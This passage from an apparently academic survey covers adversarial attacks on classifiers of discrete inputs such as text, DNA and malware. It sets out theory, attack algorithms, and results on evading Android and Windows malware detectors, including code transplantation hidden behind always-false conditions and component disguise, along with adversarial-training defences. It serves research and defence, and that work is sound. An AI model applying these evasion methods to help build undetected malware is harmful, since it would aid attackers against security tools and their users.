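where the whole space of possible images has volume 1 and C depends on the classifier. With n = 10,000 and ε = 300, this region takes up at most about 0.012% of the space, multiplied by C. People easily recognise photographs with a few altered pixels, so Pal and colleagues conclude that photographs must occupy such a small region. That is plausible, because a grid of random pixels almost never looks like a photograph. A random string of letters is almost never a readable text either, so a theorem about random strings mostly concerns inputs that no classifier will receive.

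Even if each class occupies a small region, a classifier may not be robust, because the regions of two classes may touch. Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier exists if the classes also lie far enough apart. Film reviews can fail this condition when an attack is limited only by the number of words it changes, because replacing "superb" with "awful" moves a review from one class to the other.

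The theorem also assumes the attacker can replace any symbol with any other. In the coin example, an attacker who may only turn heads into tails can only move away from the errors. Someone who may write only in the unused gaps of a program may also be unable to reach an error if all nearby errors require changes to the program's code. But a malware author who can add 10,000 bytes doesn't need an error within 3% of the original file.

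The definition of "error" matters too. Mahloujifar and colleagues count an altered input as an error if the classifier's answer differs from the true answer for that altered input, even if the alteration changed the true answer. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules that require several features to be present at once, and their formulas show how much this definition can matter. Suppose a program is malicious whenever it has features 1 and 2, but the detector raises an alarm only if it has all of features 1 to 20. For random inputs, flipping the detector's answer takes ten feature changes on average, while producing an error takes at most three. The attacker can usually just add features 1 and 2 to a harmless program, which makes it malicious while the detector still labels it harmless. This is not an adversarial example in the usual sense, because the true answer has changed.

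With this definition, a perfect classifier has no errors to reach, and the theorem does not apply to it. Other definitions compare the classifier's answer for the altered input with either the true answer or the classifier's answer for the original, and can make even a perfect classifier look vulnerable. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes that researchers have studied the definition based on true errors much less than the one that requires a constant answer around each input.

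Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that S can be any set of undesired outcomes. It could contain only malicious programs that a detector misses. If 1% of random sequences fell in that set, nearly all sequences would be within 3% of some missed malicious program. But that program might not do what the attacker wants.

A perfect classifier is also hard to learn from examples. In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) proved that no non-trivial family of rules on bit strings can be learned robustly for every distribution of inputs, even if the attacker may change only one bit. For example, suppose two bits always agree in the training data, with 00 for harmless inputs and 11 for malicious ones. The true rule might depend on either bit, and the learner cannot tell which from the data, so it has to guess when an attacker changes one bit to produce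 01. For uniformly random bits, Gourdeau and colleagues found that rules requiring several bits to be 1 can be learned robustly if the number of bits the attacker may change grows no faster than the logarithm of the string's length, but not if it grows faster.

### Words that match a label by chance

*Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues, 2021) proposed another cause, which depends on the training data rather than the geometry of random strings. A large vocabulary contains many words unrelated to the correct label, and some of them will by chance occur more often in one class of the training data. If "definitely" happens to be more common in positive reviews but "certainly" is not, replacing "certainly" with "definitely" makes a review look more positive to the classifier without changing its meaning.

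For a simple model of random text, they calculated that the expected number of such words is at least

$$V\left(1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\right)\right),\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{1}{D}\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)$$

V is the number of uninformative words, D the number of words in the training data, and p an upper limit on how often each uninformative word occurs. A word counts as useful to the attacker if the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in one class to its frequency in the other exceeds γ. Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. For example, there might be 50,000 uninformative words, each making up at most one in 10,000 words, and 100,000 words of training data. If a word has to look at least twice as common in one class, γ is 0.69 and σ is about 0.32. Then γ/σ is 2.2, and 1.4% of the bell curve lies above it, so the attacker can expect at least 700 useful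 words. With ten times as much data, the bound is practically zero, because chance differences even out. Very rare words remain a problem, since even a large collection contains few examples of them.

Kuleshov and colleagues tested their attack on DNA as well as on text. DNA is a sequence of four kinds of nucleotide, and each group of three, called a codon, specifies one building block of a protein. Several codons can specify the same building block, so some substitutions leave the protein unchanged. The classifiers had to distinguish real mouse gene segments from segments with half of their nucleotides changed at random. The attack used a beam search, as HotFlip does, but tested every permitted single change instead of estimating each change's effect from the gradient. The table shows accuracy before and after the attack.

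| Task | Recurrent network (LSTM) | Convolutional network | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse DNA | 94.6% → 8.9% | 90.8% → 8.0% | 88.5% → 8.7% |
| Spam | 99.1% → 39.8% | 99.7% → 64.5% | 97.1% → 15.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 94.7% → 33.2% | 94.2% → 34.5% | 88.0% → 44.5% |
| Real and fake news | 93.1% → 30.0% | 96.0% → 79.6% | 90.7% → 51.0% |

The attack changed 9% to 10% of the nucleotides in DNA sequences against the two neural networks and about 5% against naive Bayes. In text, it replaced about 10% of the words, while random replacements had little effect on the classifiers. The DNA result is striking because, unlike synonym replacement in text, it raises no dispute about whether the meaning survived.

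However, chance correlations can hardly explain it. There are only 64 codons, and the networks trained on 100,000 sequences of up to 400 nucleotides, so accidental differences in codon frequency would be tiny. A real difference is more likely, because organisms use some codons more than others with the same meaning, and random changes blur this preference. An attacker who swaps common codons for rare ones makes a real gene look like an altered one. Kuleshov and colleagues acknowledge that tokens with the same meaning can have truly different frequencies in the two classes, and that attackers can use this too.

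The text results don't clearly support the explanation either. If chance correlations in the training data were the main cause, models trained on the same reviews should share many of the same weak words. But altered Yelp reviews lowered the accuracy of the model they were made for by 44 to 62 percentage points, and lowered the accuracy of other models by only 4 to 14. The smaller drop in other models may be partly because the search stopped soon after it fooled its target. Training on slightly altered embeddings raised the DNA network's accuracy under attack from 8.9% to 33.9%, which suggests that some of the weakness lay in how the network processed the embeddings, as it would in an image network.

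### How hard the search is

Even if an adversarial example exists, the attacker has to find it among billions of combinations. Lei, Wu and colleagues proved in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2019) that finding the best set of replacements is NP-hard in general. Unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the input length.

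Their proof uses the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of a given list of numbers add up to an exact target. Suppose a text has five replaceable words, and replacing them adds 3, 8, 14, 21 and 30, respectively, to a number inside the classifier. If the classifier errs only when the total is 43, the attacker has to replace the second, third and fourth words, which add 8, 14 and 21. Trying all 32 combinations is easy with five words, but each extra word doubles the number of combinations.

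Finding the best combination of replacements is NP-hard because their effects interact, so the difficulty doesn't arise with a linear classifier. NP-hardness also applies only to finding the best attack in the worst case, while a real attacker just needs an attack that works on an ordinary input.

Lei and colleagues identified a condition under which a greedy search is guaranteed to do reasonably well. Let f(X) be the highest score for the wrong class that the attacker can reach by replacing words only at the positions in X. The function is submodular if a further position never helps more when the attacker has already changed more of the text:

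$$f(X\cup\{i\})-f(X)\;\ge\;f(Y\cup\{i\})-f(Y)\qquad\text{whenever } X\subseteq Y \text{ and } i\notin Y$$

Suppose the attacker may change five positions. Changing the five best positions would close the gap between the current score and the best possible one. Because returns diminish, their separate gains add up to at least that gap, so at least one of them closes a fifth of it or more. The greedy search picks a position at least as good, so each step leaves at most 80% of the gap that remained before it. After five steps, at most 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the original gap remains. As the number of allowed changes grows, this limit rises towards 1/e, or 37%, so the greedy search always achieves at least 63% of the best possible gain.

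The guaranteed rise may not be enough to fool the classifier. If the score has to rise by 10 and the best attack raises it by 12, the greedy search is guaranteed a rise of only 7.6. It is certain to succeed only if the best attack could raise the score by about 16 or more.

The proof also covers only very simple networks. One is a convolutional network that, like MalConv, reads its input in windows and keeps each filter's highest response. Once a filter responds strongly to one window, a strong response elsewhere adds little, so returns diminish. The proof requires that the windows don't overlap, that the final weights aren't negative, and that the attacker uses only replacements that never lower a filter's response. MalConv's windows don't overlap, but nothing prevents its final weights from being negative. The other network is a recurrent one whose running summary is a single number, while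 the recurrent network that Lei and colleagues attacked in their experiments used 512 numbers.

Those experiments suggest that greedy search can miss many successful attacks. On a convolutional network that detected fake news, a greedy search that replaced one word at a time succeeded on 28.4% of texts when it could replace up to 20% of the words. A search that used the gradient to pick five words and then tested combinations of replacements succeeded on 45.4%, in about a fifth of the time. Part of the difference may be due to random noise in the network, which could hide the small gain from a single replacement. An attack that relied on the gradient's estimates alone succeeded on 12.8%.

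Greedy search also becomes slow when an input has many features with many possible values. In *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs*, Bao, Han and colleagues (2022) used the gradient to select the most influential features, then searched among them with a bandit method, which mostly changed features that had helped the attack before but occasionally tried others. The search took between a tenth and a third of the time of competing methods. They proved a limit on how far it can fall behind the best choice, but the proof assumes that the classifier is smooth and that the benefit of changing each feature stays roughly stable, which they could check only by experiment.

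### Finding the cheapest attack

Some attack problems are small enough to solve exactly. Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018), in *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees*, represented the attacker's options as a graph. Each point is a possible version of the input, and each connection is a permitted change with a cost, which could be an amount of money. The best attack is the path with the lowest total cost from the original to any version that fools the classifier.

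Kulynych and colleagues searched the graph with A*, a standard route-finding algorithm. For each version, A* adds the cost so far to a lower limit on the remaining cost, then explores the version with the smallest total next. They obtained the lower limit by assuming the attacker could change features by fractions, as with pixels. The permitted versions are only some of the points in that continuous space, so the true cost can't be below the limit. Suppose an account scores 3 above the alarm threshold, and a change that costs 1 can lower the score by at most 1.2. The remaining cost is then at least 2.5. Because the limit never exceeds the true remaining cost, the first successful version that A* selects is guaranteed to have the lowest cost.

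They tested the method on a linear detector of automated Twitter accounts, using features such as an account's age and number of tweets. They divided each numerical feature into 20 ranges, and one change moved a feature to a neighbouring range. For the 41 accounts that the detector had flagged, evasion took an average of 2.2 changes, and making the detector at least 75% confident that an account belonged to a person took an average of 3.9.

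The smallest change needed to fool the classifier was up to 26 times as large as the estimate that allowed fractional changes, and up to 486 times as large for the high-confidence attack. A measure of robustness designed for images can therefore greatly overstate how easily an attacker can fool a classifier of discrete inputs. Discreteness did increase the change required, but two changes are still few, and the attacker could find them efficiently. A* examined up to 32 times fewer versions than a search without the lower limit. For a non-linear detector, such limits take much longer to compute, and a fast approximation may lose the guarantee.

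The attacks that made the smallest changes were less likely to work on models other than their target. They fooled four other models in 38% to 74% of cases, compared with 84% to 100% for the high-confidence attacks. An altered account that only just passes one detector may not pass another, which may also help explain why the altered Yelp reviews transferred so poorly.

### Efficient attacks and a case where none exists

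Concentration of measure implies that misclassified inputs are nearby, but doesn't provide a way to find them. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, proved that an attacker can find them in polynomial time if the symbols are independent and the classifier has a constant error rate, such as 1%. The number of changes is again proportional to √n. The attack is black-box, but the attacker must be able to draw new random inputs and check the correct label of any input. Checking a label could mean asking a person to read the text or running the program in a sandbox.

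Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, extended this to much rarer errors. If errors have probability ε and the attacker accepts a failure rate of δ, the number of changes is at most proportional to

$$\sqrt{n\,\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon\delta}}$$

which matches the existence theorem up to a constant factor. The running time grows only as a power of n, 1/ε and 1/δ.

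The algorithm goes through the sequence one symbol at a time. At each position, it uses random continuations to estimate how likely the sequence is to end in an error. For example, 2.0% of continuations might lead to an error with the current symbol and 2.2% with another. If this relative gain is large enough, the algorithm makes the change; otherwise it keeps the original symbol. Many small gains together make an error almost certain.

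Etesami and colleagues proved that an attacker who chooses all test inputs in advance may need exponentially many. An efficient attacker also has to test sequences far from the original, even though the sequence it ends up with is close. These limits apply when the attacker learns only whether the classifier gets each test input wrong. Attacks on text that use a classifier's scores have more information.

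The algorithm also works when symbols depend on earlier ones. In that case, after the attacker changes a symbol, the rest of the sequence is redrawn to fit the change, so a few changes by the attacker may produce a sequence that differs from the original almost everywhere. This suits a spammer who is still writing a message better than one who must preserve an existing text.

Dependence between symbols can even make adversarial examples infeasible to find. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) constructed a task in which every input carries a digital signature, a short code that is easy to check but hard to forge. Each input also contains the key for checking its signature, encoded so that replacing the key takes many changes. The classifier rejects any input whose signature does not match its content. An attacker with unlimited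 time could find adversarial examples by trying every possible signature, but an attacker with realistic computing power cannot find one without breaking the signature scheme.

This doesn't contradict the efficient attacks on independent symbols, because a signature depends on everything it signs, so the symbols in a signed input aren't independent. Garg and colleagues proved that a similar gap is possible even when the classifier must always give an answer, but left open whether it occurs in practical tasks such as recognising images. Ordinary text classifiers had shown no sign of such protection against attacks like TextFooler.

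## Attacks that must yield a working program, 2019 to 2026

Many attacks on malware detectors up to 2019 altered only a list of features, without showing that any working program had them. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) noted that only about 40 of more than 1,600 recent papers on adversarial machine learning dealt with malware, and that many of those 40 altered only features. They set out what an attack on real objects has to achieve, then carried one out on Android apps.

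### What a real attack has to satisfy

A detector first applies a feature mapping φ, which turns an app z into a list of numbers x = φ(z). The inverse feature-mapping problem arises because φ has no inverse. Many different apps can produce the same list, and some lists, such as one that records a map screen but none of the code needed to display it, match no app.

The attacker can't trace a gradient back through φ either. If φ only checks whether a component is present, its output jumps from 0 to 1 with no rate of change in between. An image network also computes internal features that nobody can turn back into a unique image, but it uses smooth operations, so the attacker can still work out how each pixel affects the result.

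Without an inverse or a gradient, the attacker has to search among changes to the app itself:

$$\min_T\; f\big(\varphi(T(z))\big)=f(x+\delta+\eta)$$

T is a sequence of changes to the app, and f is negative when the detector gives the answer the attacker wants. The intended change to the features is δ, and η contains the side-effect features, which change only because the app has to keep working. For example, a new screen may need extra code and a permission, each of which can be a separate feature.

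T must also satisfy four constraints, which Pierazzi and colleagues found scattered through earlier work but never stated together.

| Constraint | Image | Text | Android app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available transformations: what the attacker can change | Pixel values between 0 and 255 | Characters and words | Code, by adding only |
| Preserved semantics: what has to stay the same | The object shown | The meaning | What the app does when it runs |
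| Plausibility: what has to convince a person | A change too small to see | A text with few edits | Code that looks as if it came from a real app |
| Robustness to preprocessing: what the change has to survive | Compression | Spelling correction | Removal of code that never runs |

Several earlier attacks fail the last constraint. Grosse and colleagues added permissions that the app never used, which a defender can detect and remove before classifying the app. A defender can also detect and remove redundant bytes at the end of a Windows program. An attack may still reveal a weakness in the model even if simple cleaning defeats it, but Pierazzi and colleagues point out that the brittle features it exploits are usually the first to change when a defender improves the model.

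### Two conditions and a toy app

Pierazzi and colleagues proved that one condition is necessary for an attack to succeed and another is sufficient. A detector with five features can illustrate both. It adds up the weights of the features an app has and raises an alarm if the total is above 0.

| Feature | Weight | Present in the malware |
|---|---|---|
| Sends text messages | +4 | Yes |
| Contacts an unusual web address | +2 | Yes |
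| Contains a map screen | −3 | No |
| Contains a high-score table | −4 | No |
| Reads the phone's location | +2 | No |

The malware scores 6. Suppose the attacker can only add features. Adding the map screen and the high-score table would bring the score to −1, so there is a feature list that fools the detector, which is necessary for any app to succeed. If the high-score table had a weight of only −2, the lowest possible score would be 1, and the attacker would know without building anything that no app could succeed.

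This reasoning works only if the limits on the feature list are no stricter than those on the real app. For example, a failed search under the cap that Grosse and colleagues set doesn't show that a malware author would fail.

Meeting the necessary condition does not guarantee success. If every available map screen also reads the phone's location, the finished app has all five features and scores 1, so the detector still catches it. The location feature is the side effect η, and it cancels the small margin the attacker had in theory.

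The sufficient condition also requires that the attacker be able to produce every permitted change to the feature list exactly, with no side effects. Attackers can do this with digital images because they can set each pixel independently. In the toy app, the attacker would need a map screen that doesn't use the location. But an attack can succeed even when this condition fails. If reading the location had a weight of only +0.5, the app with all five features would score −0.5 and evade the detector, even though the attacker could not produce the intended list.

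### Moving harmless code into malicious apps

In their own attack, Pierazzi and colleagues copied pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones, a technique known as software transplantation. They copied each piece together with the other code it depended on, so it looked like part of a real app. They placed the copied code behind a condition that is always false when the app runs, so the code never ran. The condition's outcome is hard to determine by reading the code, so automatic tools could not easily recognise the copied code as dead code and remove it.

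The researchers collected code for the 500 features that most strongly led the detector to classify an app as harmless, with up to five pieces of code per feature. They inserted each piece into a nearly empty app to estimate its side effects and discarded it if its features looked malicious overall. To attack a malware app, they ranked the remaining pieces by how much each would lower the app's score and added them in that order until the predicted score was low enough. They allowed a piece to add at most one new permission, and none that Android lists as dangerous, because early trials had produced apps with suspiciously many permissions.

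The dataset contained about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, of which 17,625 were malicious. The targets were DREBIN, a linear detector that shares its name with the app collection Grosse and colleagues had used, and Sec-SVM, a version of DREBIN that limits the size of each weight. This limit forces an attacker to change more features, because no single feature has as much influence as the top words did in the 2005 maximum entropy spam filter.

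Every altered app the tool produced evaded its target, whether the attack only just crossed the threshold or aimed for a score typical of harmless apps. However, the tool failed with an error on some apps, and Pierazzi and colleagues left these out of the success rate.

| Target | Apps produced when aiming just past the threshold | Apps produced when aiming for a typical harmless score |
|---|---|---|
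| DREBIN | 89.5% | 85% |
| Sec-SVM | 80.4% | 73.3% |

Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the errors to bugs in a research tool rather than to any limit on the attack. That is reasonable as a claim about what is possible, but an attacker with this tool would still have failed on one app in ten against DREBIN and one in four in the hardest setting. Failures were more common when the attack had to add more code, so Sec-SVM provided some protection in a way its designers had not intended.

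Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds per app and never more than about 33 minutes. The altered apps mostly stayed within the normal range for harmless apps in size and similar statistics. Evading Sec-SVM required more new features than evading DREBIN, but the apps altered to evade each detector differed little in these statistics. Pierazzi and colleagues concluded that counting changed features, as Sec-SVM's designers had done, overstates how much harder a detector is to attack.

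### Whether the altered apps still worked

Pierazzi and colleagues installed and started the altered apps on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone, which they described as a basic check that the apps were not fundamentally damaged. They relied on the always-false conditions to preserve the malicious behaviour. In *DroidBreaker* (2026), Scano, Soi and colleagues tested this assumption more strictly by running each original app and its altered version on a real phone for four minutes, with the same simulated taps. An altered app passed if it caused no serious errors, ran none of the added calls, and still made the monitored system calls that the original had made.

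Scano and colleagues began with 100 malicious apps per detector. The original transplantation code produced four altered apps against DREBIN, none of which ran, and no apps against Sec-SVM. They traced the failures to incompatibilities between the tools the code depends on and repaired them in two stages. They also tested two other published attacks. ADE, from 2020, makes smaller changes and disguises existing code. AdvDroidZero, from 2023, is a black-box attack that transplants code. ADE produced no apps from their data, so they used altered apps its authors had released.

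| Attack | Apps that installed | Ran without the errors tested for | Behaved like the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplantation, original code | 4 of 4 produced | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Transplantation, after first repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Transplantation, after second repair | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 or 38 of 50 |
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
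| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

The paper gives both 32 and 38 for the repaired transplantation attack. Either way, at least 12 of the 50 apps installed and ran but did not behave like the original, a failure that an installation test would not detect. The test phone ran Android 11, which came out after the original experiment, so the attack may have worked better on the Android versions of its time. The stricter test also produces errors. Two of DroidBreaker's four failures came from apps that also broke when the researchers unpacked and repacked them without changes, and the other two came from gaps in the monitoring software.

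Scano and colleagues also found that the transplantation attack changed more features than predicted. The predicted averages were 5.0 features against DREBIN and 13.3 against Sec-SVM, but the finished apps differed in 20.7 and 26.6. The repaired attack still evaded both detectors every time, perhaps because code from harmless apps mostly adds harmless features.

DroidBreaker avoids most side effects by adding or disguising single components, such as a permission or a web address, instead of importing whole pieces of code. Before the attack, it discards changes that prevent the app from being rebuilt. It then records the effect of each remaining change in a table E, with one row per feature and one column per change:

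$$x' = x+\Pi(Et)$$

The list t contains a 1 for each change the attacker makes and a 0 for each change left out. The projection Π corrects impossible values, for instance when two changes add the same feature and the sum is 2 instead of 1. In the toy app, the column for the map screen has a 1 for the map and a 1 for the location. Adding the map screen therefore changes the score by a net −3 + 2 = −1, while adding the high-score table lowers it by the full 4. The attacker can now rank changes to the app directly, with side effects included.

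Scano and colleagues found that simple text matching was enough to fill in the table for DREBIN, although Pierazzi and colleagues had considered it generally infeasible to calculate side effects in advance. DroidBreaker evaded DREBIN and Sec-SVM on every app, changing an average of 1.0 features for DREBIN and 6.2 for Sec-SVM. An attack that edited feature lists freely, without building any apps, had to change just as many features. For these two detectors, the inverse feature-mapping problem therefore offered almost no protection once the attacker had precise tools. DroidBreaker increased app size by an average of 0.17%, compared with 23.87% for transplantation.

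DroidBreaker also worked as a black-box attack that used the detector's score. With at most ten tests per app, it evaded an average of 96% of detections on older apps and 85% on newer ones. AdvDroidZero, with up to 40 tests, reached 84% on older apps and 31% on newer ones. If apps that no longer behave like the original count as failures, the results on older apps fall to about 88% for DroidBreaker and 48% for AdvDroidZero.

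The effect on commercial products was smaller. Scano and colleagues submitted apps to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with about 70 scanners. On average, 27% of the scanners flagged the original malware and 13% flagged the altered versions. Giving the apps a new digital signature, without changing their code, reduced the share to 22%, evidently because some scanners had recognised exact copies of known files. Across the malware families listed in the paper, the average number of scanners that still flagged an app after the attack ranged from 6 to 15.

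### Rewriting Windows programs

The early attacks on networks that read raw bytes changed only bytes that never run. Kolosnjaji and colleagues had suggested that finer changes to the program would be harder to counter than padding at the end of the file. In 2021, Keane Lucas and colleagues changed the code that runs. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) describes two kinds of change they made. One replaces instructions with others that have the same effect, and the other moves groups of instructions elsewhere in the program and connects them with jumps.

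For example, adding 5 to a number gives the same result as subtracting −5, but the two instructions consist of different bytes. The processor also records whether a calculation produced a carry, and the two instructions can set this record differently. Swapping one for the other is therefore safe only if no later instruction reads the record before it is overwritten. An attacker has to check for such dependences in every rewrite, but can usually set bytes that never run to any value.

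These changes let the attacker use the part of the file that a defender can't simply delete, and depend less on the few unused bytes in the file's gaps. But the attacker can no longer choose each byte freely, because only a few alternatives have the same effect.

Later attacks changed the order in which a program's parts call each other. MalGuise, from 2024, reroutes some of a program's function calls through added instructions that have no effect of their own. It tries different combinations, keeps those that lower the detector's score most, and builds on them. Li and colleagues tested it on AdvDA, a detector that adapts to new malware every month using 500 newly labelled programs. They relied on MalGuise's design to keep the programs working and don't report testing whether they still worked.

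AdvDA converts each program file into an image and classifies it with a network pretrained on photographs. This let Li and colleagues attack the same detector in two ways. They altered the image with projected gradient descent, using full knowledge of the network, and altered the program with MalGuise, using only the detector's score. The table shows the average share of detected malware that each attack got past the detector.

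| Detector | Image attack, cap of 2/255 | MalGuise |
|---|---|---|
| AdvDA without a defence | 100% | 12.9% |
| Best version trained on altered images | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| Trained on recent malware altered by MalGuise | 100% | 5.1% |
| Trained on recent and older malware altered by MalGuise | 100% | 3.2% |

The difference between 100% and 12.9% without a defence does not by itself show that programs are much harder to attack than images, because the image attack had more information and its altered images did not have to correspond to working programs. MalGuise was also much more effective against a version of MalConv, which reads raw bytes. Li and colleagues found that it succeeded there with more than 90% of the malware in the same test set. They think AdvDA resists MalGuise because a network trained on photographs responds mainly to large patterns, while MalGuise changes the image in only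 a few places.

The results for MalGuise also varied a lot from month to month, and the test included only malware that all nine versions of the detector had caught before the attack. In some months and settings, this left fewer than 100 programs to test.

### Training on realistic and unrealistic attacks

Training on altered images protected AdvDA from image attacks but made little difference against MalGuise. The reverse was also true. Li and colleagues attribute this to the image attack changing every pixel slightly, while MalGuise makes larger changes in a few places. Training on altered images therefore brings little benefit if only programs can reach the detector. It also reduces detection of unaltered malware, from 70.3% for the undefended detector to 57.5% for the version in the second row.

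Training on recent malware altered by MalGuise left detection almost unchanged at 70.0%. Altering the older training malware as well reduced detection to 31.3% and made training about 77 times slower, but improved results against the attack by only another two percentage points.

*How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) cites a similar finding from a 2023 study by Salijona Dyrmishi and colleagues. In fields where features do not map directly to real objects, training on realistic attacks can protect a model much better than training on unrealistic ones.

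Protection can carry over between attacks that have more in common. In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023) found that training a raw-byte detector on some attacks made it more robust to others. According to a summary of their results in CPS-VO's *Securing Safety-Critical Machine Learning Algorithms* (2023), ordinary data augmentation, which trains on varied copies of the data, did not stop the strongest attacks. A general gradient-guided method from other fields with discrete inputs did help, as did training on lower-effort versions of the attack the detector would later face. In the best case, training on these versions cut an attack's success rate from 90% to 5%.

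Faster versions of these attacks matter because training and testing both need many altered programs, and each one takes time to produce. In *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, Lucas, Lin and colleagues (2024) looked for quick measurements that predict robustness. They could use these to identify the most robust of a group of detectors with about 20% to 50% of the usual computation.

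Tsingenopoulos and colleagues reduced the work in a different way, by altering descriptions of programs instead of the programs themselves. They attacked the part of a commercial antivirus product that classifies sandbox reports, which list what a program did while it ran, such as the files it opened and the commands it executed. Their method, AutoRobust, could add entries to a report and replace most kinds of entry, but could not remove any. It also kept the report consistent, for example by renaming a file in every entry where it appeared.

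AutoRobust uses reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The agent altered malware reports until the detector classified them as harmless, and the detector then trained on the altered reports. An average report had about 1,000 entries. After 15 rounds of attack and training, the researchers trained a new agent from scratch and ran it on reports set aside for testing. The table shows how often the new agent made malware pass as harmless.

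| Training of the detector | Success with up to 1,000 changes | Success with up to 2,000 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.8% | 80.2% |
| On gradient attacks | 72.2% | 71.8% |
| With AutoRobust | 0.0% | 1.6% |

Gradient attacks hardly helped because most of the altered inputs they produce don't correspond to any possible report. AutoRobust used only changes that an attacker could make, and accuracy on unaltered reports stayed at about 99%.

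Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also proved a theorem that links a detector's robustness to how often the best possible attacker succeeds using a given set of changes. If that attacker succeeds with 5% of programs, the detector is robust with a probability of 95%. But a trained agent may not be the best possible attacker, so the detector isn't proven safe even if the agent never succeeds. The malware also came from only three families, chosen because they show their behaviour without an internet connection.

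Editing reports instead of programs made the training feasible. A full session took about 45 hours, while the researchers estimated that altering and running real programs at every step would have taken an average of seven years on their equipment. They checked by hand that the same kinds of changes could be made to a few real programs without breaking the malware. A defender can reasonably train on edited reports because training requires only feature lists that a real attack could produce, whereas an attacker has to deliver a working program.

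### Learning a strategy instead of a sample

In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to attack Android malware detectors. At each step, their agent either adds another piece of transplanted code or submits the app to the detector. It earns a large reward for evasion and loses a point for every addition and every failed submission. The agent trains on a stand-in detector and then attacks the real target, which returns only the label "malicious" or "harmless".

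The researchers tested 1,764 combinations of stand-in and target, which could differ in design, features and year of training data. To compare strategies fairly, they gave each attack the same pieces of code and allowed up to 20 submissions per app.

| How the attack chooses additions | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| REPLICANT's learned strategy | 78.8% |
| Greedy choice, as in Pierazzi and colleagues' attack | 65.2% |
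| Tree search, as in AdvDroidZero | 61.5% |
| At random | 59.4% |
| Random additions, kept if the stand-in's score falls | 56.6% |

Random choice did about as well as two published methods. An attack's success in this setting evidently depends more on which changes are available and how often the attacker may try than on a clever search. When the stand-in had the same design and features as the target, REPLICANT's success rate rose to 96.6%, with an average of 3.6 submissions.

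The learned strategy also transferred much better than apps that had already been altered. Apps that REPLICANT had altered to fool the stand-in evaded the target only 43.3% of the time, because the attacker could not adjust them after a failure. Guo and colleagues' table of probabilities had a similar advantage over single altered texts.

McFadden and colleagues calculated these rates from the known effect of each piece of code on the features, without building and running an app at every step. Many transplanted apps failed in the tests by Scano and colleagues, so the share of working malware that would evade the detectors is probably lower. The comparison between strategies is more reliable because all of them used the same pieces of code.

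For defence, they trained detectors over 15 rounds on apps altered by a version of REPLICANT with full access to the detector. This reduced the average success rate to 9.9% for REPLICANT and 16.3% for the greedy attack. When detectors were trained on the greedy attack instead, the rates were 62.4% for REPLICANT and 35.6% for the greedy attack. The greedy attack keeps choosing the same few additions, so it produces training data with little variety. REPLICANT's agent tries many different combinations while it is learning, and all the successful ones go into the training data.

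In the first month, the defence lowered the average F1 score, which combines missed malware and false alarms and is 100 for a perfect detector, from 80.4 to 74.8. Over three years without updates, the score averaged 26.7 for ordinary detectors and 29.5 for hardened ones, because both malware and harmless apps kept changing. Monthly updates with newly labelled apps raised the average for ordinary detectors to 49.8. Updates that also included newly altered malware gave the hardened detectors an average of 49.0 and held REPLICANT's success rate below 1%. But the attacking agents in this test had finished learning before the updates began, and a real attacker could keep learning.

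To test what happens when attackers gain new options, McFadden and colleagues also trained detectors against half of the available pieces of code. The version of REPLICANT with full access succeeded with 8.7% of malware when it could use only that half, and with 91.3% when it could use all the pieces. Even with the full set, REPLICANT only adds code. DroidBreaker can also disguise existing components, which gives an attacker a way to lower the score even of a monotone classifier, whose score never falls when the attacker adds features.

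## Whether altered texts keep their meaning, 2020 to 2026

Malware researchers can run an altered program to check whether it still works, but only readers can tell whether an altered sentence keeps its meaning. Image researchers largely avoid this problem because they can make changes too small to see. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) noted in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that text has no clear equivalent of such changes. Attacks on text therefore need a separate test of whether the meaning has changed, and a stricter test can cut an attack's success rate from nearly 100% to nearly zero.

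### How bad substitutions pass the checks

An attack may try hundreds of altered texts for each success, far too many for people to check, so attack programs rely on automatic checks of meaning. The most common check measures the cosine similarity between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words or texts. The similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The program can compare the old word with the new one, or the whole text before and after the change.

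In the invented sentence "After two weeks of waiting, we finally heard this morning that the bank had approved our application for a loan," replacing "approved" with "rejected" reverses the news. If a simple encoder adds up one embedding per word, and all these embeddings have the same length and unrelated directions, the two versions have a cosine similarity of 0.95 because they share 19 of their 20 words. A check with a threshold of 0.9 would accept the change. In a 50-word text, one reversed word would leave a similarity of 0.98. Real encoders are better than this, but they also condense a whole text into one list of numbers, in which a single word may count for little.

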